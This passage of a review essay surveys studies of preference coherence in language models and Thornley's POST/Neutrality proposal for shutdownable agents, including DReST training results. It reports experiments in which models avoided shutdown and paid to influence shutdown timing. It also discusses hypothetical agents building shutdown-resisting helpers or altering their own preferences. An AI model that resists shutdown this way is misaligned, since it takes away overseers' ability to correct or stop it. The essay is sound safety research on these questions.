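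The trend fits the coherence argument, but it could have a cause other than the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes. A model that has learned to imitate people's writing more accurately might give more consistent answers even if it has never lost anything by being inconsistent. The utilities of larger models also resemble each other more closely, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

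### Preferences that do not motivate

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, but in this test the models only answered questions.

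In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect how well a model works. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices in comparisons left out of the fit with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was promised that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

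| First version of the prompt | Second version | Contests won by the first, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap in utility did not help, and the models worked no better even for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for no prize. But they could do better work, since urging them to do their best improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

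A model might ignore the promise because it doesn't believe in the sponsor. The result for harmful outcomes counts against this explanation, although training to avoid helping with harm could produce that result on its own. Developers may also have trained models to work equally well whatever is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The competition didn't cover every preference or model, and cost kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the latest frontier models.

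These findings matter because the coherence argument is about what agents do. A money pump needs an agent that trades, and a utility function that fits a model's answers may not fit its trades. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) could narrow this gap. It estimates the same preferences separately from standard choice questions and from how models play strategic games, so the two estimates can be compared.

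### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may also fail when the outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the list of 500 and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from worst to best. For an outcome about an endangered species, for example, the versions might range from a slightly slower decline to a full recovery. After checking the ladders for ambiguity, they kept 100.

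They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a better step over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse step over that statement. On average, 59.5 per cent of the ladders' seven-step curves met this condition. Scores ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a model not trained to follow instructions, to 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, which lets a model work through a question before it answers.

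When the models compared two steps from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. However, their choices between a step and something else often did not reflect this ranking.

Size did not explain the differences well. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored as follows.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
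| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model scored highest both with and without reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. This holds within the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

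One changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail the test, and most curves came close to rising steadily. But a completely flat curve passes. This is an easy way to pass, though a flat curve can be coherent, for instance if the other statement is better than everything on the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58 per cent of them showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also made such trends rarer in all three versions of GPT-5.4, so part of its benefit may come from choices that no longer depend on the step.

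### Noise or several rankings

Inconsistent answers may be noise around one ranking, or they may follow a pattern that no single ranking could produce. Probabilistic versions of transitivity help distinguish these two cases. Let p(A, B) be the probability that a model chooses A over B, and suppose that p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least 1/2.
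- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least as high as the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

If a model chooses tea over coffee 70 per cent of the time and coffee over water 80 per cent of the time, the weak condition requires it to choose tea over water at least 50 per cent of the time, and the strong condition at least 80 per cent.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports an early test in which ten Llama models chose between simple gambles in 60,000 trials. There were few violations of the weak condition or of a second model of transitive choice, all in models with extra training for conversation.

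Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested models against the strong condition. Choices satisfy it if each option has one fixed score and the model adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score. Seven models compared every pair within each of four sets of 50: jokes, people in dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and radioactive half-lives. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than such noise could explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of the options at a time.

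This alone does not rule out the kind of fit that Mazeika and colleagues used, because their formula allows some outcomes to have a higher variance than others. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5, the formula gives A an 84 per cent chance of being preferred to B, and B a 60 per cent chance of being preferred to C, but A only a 69 per cent chance of being preferred to C. That violates the strong condition even though the means give a single ranking.

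Some of the violations break the weak condition too. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No means and variances in Thurstone's formula can produce such a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they switch between several consistent rankings. Such switching can produce cycles, as majority votes can on the company board whose directors disagree. A formula with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. For the runaway-car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the estimate was also almost five for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, where only one ranking is correct. The different rankings may therefore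 be different ways of guessing rather than different values.

#### A ranking made by averaging

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations, such as physical harm or disloyalty, was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

| What the choices have to fit | Sets that passed |
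|---|---|
| One ranking, which at least half the choices in every pair follow | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, which at least nine-tenths of the choices in every pair follow | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The last row suggests that switching between rankings may not fully explain a model's choices, even if several rankings predict them better than one does.

Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging each model's answers over its 12 sets hid this instability. Four of the five models then had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, but the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the sets they came from.

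A small example shows how this can happen.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 60% | A cycle |
| Reversed order | 40% | 90% | 10% | B, then A, then C |
| Average | 65% | 90% | 35% | A, then B, then C |

Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders of the options. They argue that a model which always answers "A" is expressing indifference, and show that averaging makes the utilities fit better. Their interpretation is reasonable for a single pair, but a good fit to averaged answers doesn't show that the model has the same ranking each time someone asks it. Wasson and colleagues recorded only immediate answers, so their models might have done better if allowed to reason before answering.

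### Portfolios and prices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more coherence in a narrower task. Twelve models chose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Their choices were transitive or very nearly so, and they rejected investments that were worse in both respects. All were risk-averse, though to different degrees.

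However, moving an investment to another place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it over the others, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change the strength of the preference between the first two. The ranking stayed fairly stable, so these effects altered choices only when two investments were nearly tied. Return and risk are two numbers, and a simple formula can rank every combination of them, which may be why models are more consistent here than about moral principles. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, so training can directly produce a coherent preference.

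Prices give a stricter test, because the sizes of the answers have to be consistent, as well as their order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to six models and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model's answers are that the person would pay at most $500 for one flight and $400 for another. The person should then be willing to pay up to $100 more for the first flight than for the second. If the model gives $40 when asked for this difference directly, no single set of values fits its answers.

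Ford and colleagues asked each question many times to separate this kind of mismatch from noise, since averaging the answers removes noise but leaves any consistent mismatch between two questions. They found large mismatches, especially between the two types of question. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, and the test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to that person, so the results are weaker evidence about any preferences the models themselves may have.

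### What a forced choice hides

Most of these experiments force the model to pick an option, which builds completeness into the design. A model with a preferential gap must still choose, and the analysis records its choice as a preference, a tie or noise. The "completeness" that Buchanan and Foster measure is only the chance that a model replies with one of the listed options. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and find that larger models choose the same outcome more reliably. But a model with a gap could choose the same outcome every time if it had a fixed rule for such cases.

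Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and take gaps in a language model's preferences for irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to an observer, because they may choose differently at different times. Their result concerns the people whose choices developers use to train AI systems, but the same could happen when a researcher forces a language model to choose.

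#### Adding a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth, middle option, it chose that option for every pair. This undermines the claim that the model has a deep bias, but it doesn't show that the model values all lives equally, since it may have learned that "No preference" is the proper thing to say.

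*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when they compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. When the researchers excluded these answers, the rest predicted much better what the models chose in concrete dilemmas that forced a choice. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the ranking of values from its stated preferences and the ranking from its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that forced answers mix firm preferences with arbitrary ones. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

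The apparent effect of capability also depended on which answers the researchers allowed. More capable models had rankings that matched more closely when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. There was no such trend when both kinds of question allowed them, or when neither did.

Neutral answers still don't show whether a model's preferences contain a tie or a gap. "Depends" might only mean that the question leaves out important details. Models can also miss a gap in preferences they are given. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models received a list of preferences and had to work out which of two bundles the list favoured. When the list did not settle the matter, the correct answer was "can't decide". Two models almost never gave that answer, although they correctly answered all the matching questions that had a definite answer.

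#### A sweetening test for models

A sweetening test would check for preferential gaps without relying on the model to describe them. An example from Mazeika and colleagues comes close to such a test. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that it was indifferent at $3,000, but a preferential gap would explain the answers equally well, since changing the sum by thousands of dollars can be enough to create a preference where there was a gap.

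A proper test would use much smaller steps. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,010 over the car whichever option came first. If it kept answering "A" for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, it could not be indifferent between the car and each of those sums, because it presumably prefers more money to less.

Noise makes the results harder to interpret, but strong stochastic transitivity can help. Suppose a model chooses $3,100 over $3,000 in 99 per cent of trials and chooses the car over $3,000 in half. If its choices came from fixed scores with the same noise on each, it would choose $3,100 over the car at least 99 per cent of the time. If it did so only about half the time, it might have a gap, or it might be switching between complete rankings, some of which put the car above both sums and some below.

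Researchers could try to separate these two explanations with a series of trades. They could give the model $3,000, let it swap the money for the car, and then offer to buy the car back for $2,990. A model that switched rankings between offers would sometimes accept both trades and lose $10. A model with a gap in its preferences that followed a policy like Thornley's would keep the car, because it had already turned down $3,000.

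## Training agents to have incomplete preferences

If an agent can have preferential gaps without losing anything, a designer might introduce them deliberately. Thornley proposes doing this to solve the shutdown problem, the problem of building capable AI agents that pursue goals well but never resist being turned off.

It is complicated to give an agent exactly the goals people want, or even just a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. The narrower target still depends on what people want, because avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance and avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. Thornley looks for a simpler condition that would keep an agent safe even if its goals turned out badly wrong.

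### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Theorems proved by Nate Soares and co-authors in 2015 and by Thornley in 2024 imply that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about shutdown. For example, an agent might rank its possible futures by how many paperclips it makes. If it will make 100 whether or not someone presses its shutdown button now, it is indifferent. If staying on would mean one more paperclip, it has a reason to stop anyone pressing the button. If staying on would mean one fewer, it has a reason to press the button itself. Such an agent is neutral only when the outcomes tie exactly, and ties are rare for an agent that notices enough differences to be useful.

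*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists six assumptions behind the part of the 2024 proof that links preferences to behaviour. They include transitivity, backward induction and a weak form of independence. Another is that the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the results. Completeness bears on how often the agent will have any preference about the button.

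Thorstad questions the assumption about tampering. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, partly because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. This is plausible for a well-trained agent, but Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if training fails to make the agent care, so he gives up completeness instead.

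Another approach, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, keeps the agent's preferences complete and adds a correction to its utility function so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as staying on. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that this agent would act as if shutdown were impossible, and so would have no incentive to keep its off switch working.

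### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- the agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

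Suppose X is a one-hour life with three paperclips, Y is a two-hour life with five, and Y+ is a two-hour life with six. A POST-agent that likes paperclips prefers Y+ to Y, but has no preference between X and Y or between X and Y+. It fails the sweetening test, so its preferences are incomplete. Unlike most people's preferential gaps, this one would remain however many paperclips we added to either life. Petersen proved a limit on trammelling for gaps this wide.

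Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Developers can therefore train an agent to lack a preference about how long it runs before shutdown by rewarding it for varying that length, without having to know its goals.

### From POST to Neutrality

Real agents are never certain when they will shut down, so they choose between lotteries over trajectories rather than between trajectories themselves. Thornley therefore derives a condition about lotteries, called Neutrality, under which an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different shutdown times. More exactly, when two lotteries give some chance to all the same shutdown times, the agent chooses the first if it likes the first at least as much as the second given each time, and prefers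 it given at least one.

The derivation has two steps.

1. POST extends to lotteries. If two lotteries don't give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, the agent has no preference between them. This follows from POST and three further conditions, one of which is Negative Dominance, the principle that Lederman keeps at the expense of independence.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries won't pay to make some of them more likely. If someone has no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel, they won't bribe the seller to bias it. We can split any lottery into parts by length of life. The agent has no preference between these parts, so it won't pay to shift probability from one to another.

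Thornley's rule about bribes is stricter than the usual theory of incomplete preferences. In the earlier example, two utility functions give a career in law scores of (3, 1) and a career in music (1, 3), so a fair coin toss between them has expected scores of (2, 2). Suppose the agent could raise the chance of music to 90 per cent by giving up 0.1 on each score. The expected scores would then be (1.1, 2.7), which is worse on the first function and better on the second. An agent with a multi-utility representation may therefore make this trade, but Thornley's rule forbids it.

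Thornley defends the rule partly by arguing that training will teach agents to follow it. For example, if an agent chooses randomly between two identical cups of coffee, its user won't want it to bribe the barista for the left one. But the cups are equally good, whereas users often care how long an agent keeps working, so we can't assume that an agent with POST will also become neutral.

#### A worked example

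Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested language models on this point. In one question, the model has to summarise a legal case for a score out of 10. It can spend some of its time on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely, but its summary will be worse.

| | Chance of shutdown at 60,000 steps | Score if so | Chance of shutdown at 110,000 steps | Score if so | Expected score |
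|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 65% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 75% | 7 | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent declines, because the script lowers its score by two points no matter when shutdown comes. The script's only benefit is a better chance of the later shutdown, and a neutral agent won't give up points for that.

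Resisting shutdown usually works like this, since it takes time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley concludes that neutral agents will almost never resist on purpose. They might still prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. He proposes having several ways to shut the agent down.

### Complete preferences in deployment

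Thornley remarks that POST-agents will have complete preferences once deployed. POST leaves gaps in an agent's preferences only between options that give some chance to different lengths of life. A competent agent never gives any length zero probability, because no later evidence could then change its mind. All its options therefore give some chance to the same lengths.

With some further conditions, he proves that the agent ranks these options by

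u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ),

where Xₗ is what option X offers if the agent's life has length l, and uₗ(Xₗ) is the expected utility of that. In the worked example, doing nothing gets 3 + 9 = 12 and writing the script gets 1 + 7 = 8. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the option. Leaving these probabilities out makes the agent behave like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down.

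Thornley and colleagues say that no utility function can represent an agent with POST, because its preferences are incomplete. That reason no longer applies in deployment, but the conclusion still holds, because a neutral agent violates independence. Thornley illustrates this with these three lotteries, where the amounts are the agent's total earnings.

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
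|---|---|---|
| X | 80% chance, $1 | 20% chance, $6 |
| Y | 20% chance, $1 | 80% chance, $5 |
| Z | never | certain, $1 |

The agent prefers X to Y, since X pays the same after one step and more after two. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Z instead. If its life lasts two steps, it earns an average of $1.83 with X in the mixture and $2.78 with Y, so it prefers the mixture with Y. This reversal violates Independence. No utility function fits both choices given the agent's real beliefs, but an observer who could assign it any beliefs could describe it as a maximiser with a false belief about shutdown.

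The same arithmetic creates a weakness that Soares and co-authors call managing the news. Before a coin toss, a neutral agent might build a robot that will resist shutdown on the agent's behalf if the coin brings good news, but not otherwise. In one of Thornley's cases, this raises the agent's average earnings given the longer life from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs a dollar.

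### Rewarding variety

Ordinary training seldom produces random choices. If an agent can always tell what state its environment is in, it can get the highest possible reward by choosing the same way each time. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

The agent goes through the same small maze several times, collecting coins. It can press a button that delays the end of the run. It can't tell how many runs it has already done or what it did in them. In run i, the reward for a coin of value c is

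λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one.
- k is the number of possible lengths.
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The factor with λ makes a length less rewarding each time the agent repeats it. For example, if λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, then after two short runs the factor is 0.9 for a third short run and about 1.11 for a long one.

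Since the agent can't remember previous runs, it can't alternate between the lengths, so the best it can do is choose each with equal probability. In a series of two runs, the factors add up to about 1.95 if the lengths match and 2.05 if they differ. An agent that chooses the long run with probability p gets different lengths with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more runs, the policies with the highest expected reward also get the top score on two measures.

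- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects on average, where "available" means the most it could get in a run of the length it chose.
- Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, using the formula for entropy, −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l). With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90/10 split about 0.47, and always choosing the same length 0.

Their first agents, which learned a separate response to each situation in a maze, became useful and neutral without needing many more runs than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

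### Results with larger agents and language models

Cullen and colleagues applied the method to neural networks. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents in many mazes, then tested the agents in new mazes. The results below, and those for language models, come from an October 2026 revision of the paper.

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.67 |
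| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In mazes they had not trained in, DReST agents were more useful than agents trained with the ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with PPO and 17 per cent with A2C. The researchers had not expected this. The ordinary agents did better in the mazes they had trained in, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those mazes too closely.

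The language models were Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. In a typical training question, a model could either shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or shut down after 100,000 steps and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. It was meant to choose randomly between the 5 and the 9. On new kinds of task, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality after DReST, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. Their usefulness scores were at least 0.99.

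This comes close to a sweetening test. The models nearly always chose the better work for a given length, but still chose randomly between lengths across questions with different scores.

Cullen and colleagues then gave the models 500 questions like the one about the legal case. None of the training questions involved uncertainty about shutdown. A follow-up test used 300 questions in which paying to influence shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often the models paid.

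| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary fine-tuning | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced the share of such answers by 5 to 20 percentage points in the main test and by 17 to 27 points when the gains were small. This supports Thornley's prediction that POST pushes agents towards Neutrality. A neutral agent would never pay, but all four models still paid in at least about two thirds of cases in the main test.

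Randomness pulls any rate towards 50 per cent, so more random answers could explain part of the drop, but not why Qwen3-14B and Granite 4.2 8B fell below 50 per cent on the small gains (Granite only just). The models also still chose sensibly in other cases. They influenced shutdown at least 94 per cent of the time when this improved their work at one or both lengths, and at most 8 per cent of the time when it made both their work and their expected score worse.

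The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model. The researchers later found that some of their language-model results were partly caused by the order of the options. A model that tends to pick the first option will seem to choose at random if the order changes. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. Almost all the randomness remained when they compared answers to questions with the options in a fixed order.

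The models were still only answering questions about imaginary shutdowns. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments with prizes showed that a model's stated choices may not carry over to how it works.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that the method imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they would be better off having kept the money. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, and a neutral agent similarly ignores that it could live longer and do more.

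The usefulness measure doesn't count this loss. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that chooses between them at random, with equal probability, and then collects every coin in that run gets 50.5 coins on average. That is about half of what it could have had, but it still gets the maximum usefulness score of 1. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because we can always add coins to the longer run.

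Thornley expects the deployed agent to choose between lotteries, so it won't toss a coin to decide when to shut down. It can also invest. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step. Summed over the two possible trajectory lengths, taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. A neutral robot will also wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road. Only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory, so a crash that leaves the robot useless counts as a bad outcome within a trajectory of the same length.

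One of Thornley's own cases, however, shows how much a neutral agent can give up. An agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. The chance of shutdown before then is 99 per cent if it steals and 1 per cent if it works. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3, yet a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more than working whether or not the agent is shut down early.

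Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way, but points out that they will let us shut them down and retrain them to care about the law. This is a good answer if the first mistakes are small, but less reassuring if an agent can do serious damage before anyone shuts it down.

Whether the drawback is worth accepting also depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad considers the evidence thin. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided a shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs so that they could finish some maths problems. When asked to allow the shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 avoided it in 2 per cent of runs or fewer, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Nothing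 serious was at stake in these tasks, so they are weak evidence of what a dangerous agent would do.

### Changing itself or building others

An agent with POST might change its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley argues that resolute choice protects the agent from the pumps against incomplete preferences. But neutral agents also violate independence, so they are exposed to the pumps against that axiom too. He replies that changing its own preferences will probably be difficult for an agent and take a lot of resources. He adds that people would probably notice the attempt, because a neutral agent wouldn't spend extra resources on hiding it when secrecy would only help it to avoid shutdown.

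POST does not prevent a neutral agent from building other agents to help with its work, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. To make a capable agent without POST, the original agent would have to change a copy's preferences without damaging its abilities. It would then have the problem of making sure the new agent did what it wanted.

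This makes accidental trouble less likely, but an agent could use an existing model that another developer trained without POST instead of building its own helpers.

### Assistants for people who can't compare

Benavoli and colleagues argued in December 2025 that AI assistants need to allow for incomplete preferences because the people they serve have them. They study a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn that utility from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let the person either approve the plan or switch the robot off.

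Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 6 if they never make mistakes, and 5 if they choose wrongly a tenth of the time. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, acting is worth 10 and deferring to the same fallible person is worth only 9. In the game, deferring to a fallible person is never the best choice for a robot that is certain what the person wants. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

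Preferential gaps make this problem worse. People who have to choose despite a gap look irrational to the robot, so it has less reason to leave decisions to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want developers to let people say that they can't compare two answers, and to train systems that can learn several utility functions for one person.

For the shutdown problem, they drop continuity instead. If the robot adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. They propose giving the instruction absolute priority, so that the task matters only when two actions are equally obedient. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

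Exact ties would be rare under uncertainty, as with Barrington's absolute duties, so the robot's task would hardly ever affect what it does. The robot also has to recognise what counts as evading an instruction, and Thornley designed POST to avoid complicated targets of this kind.
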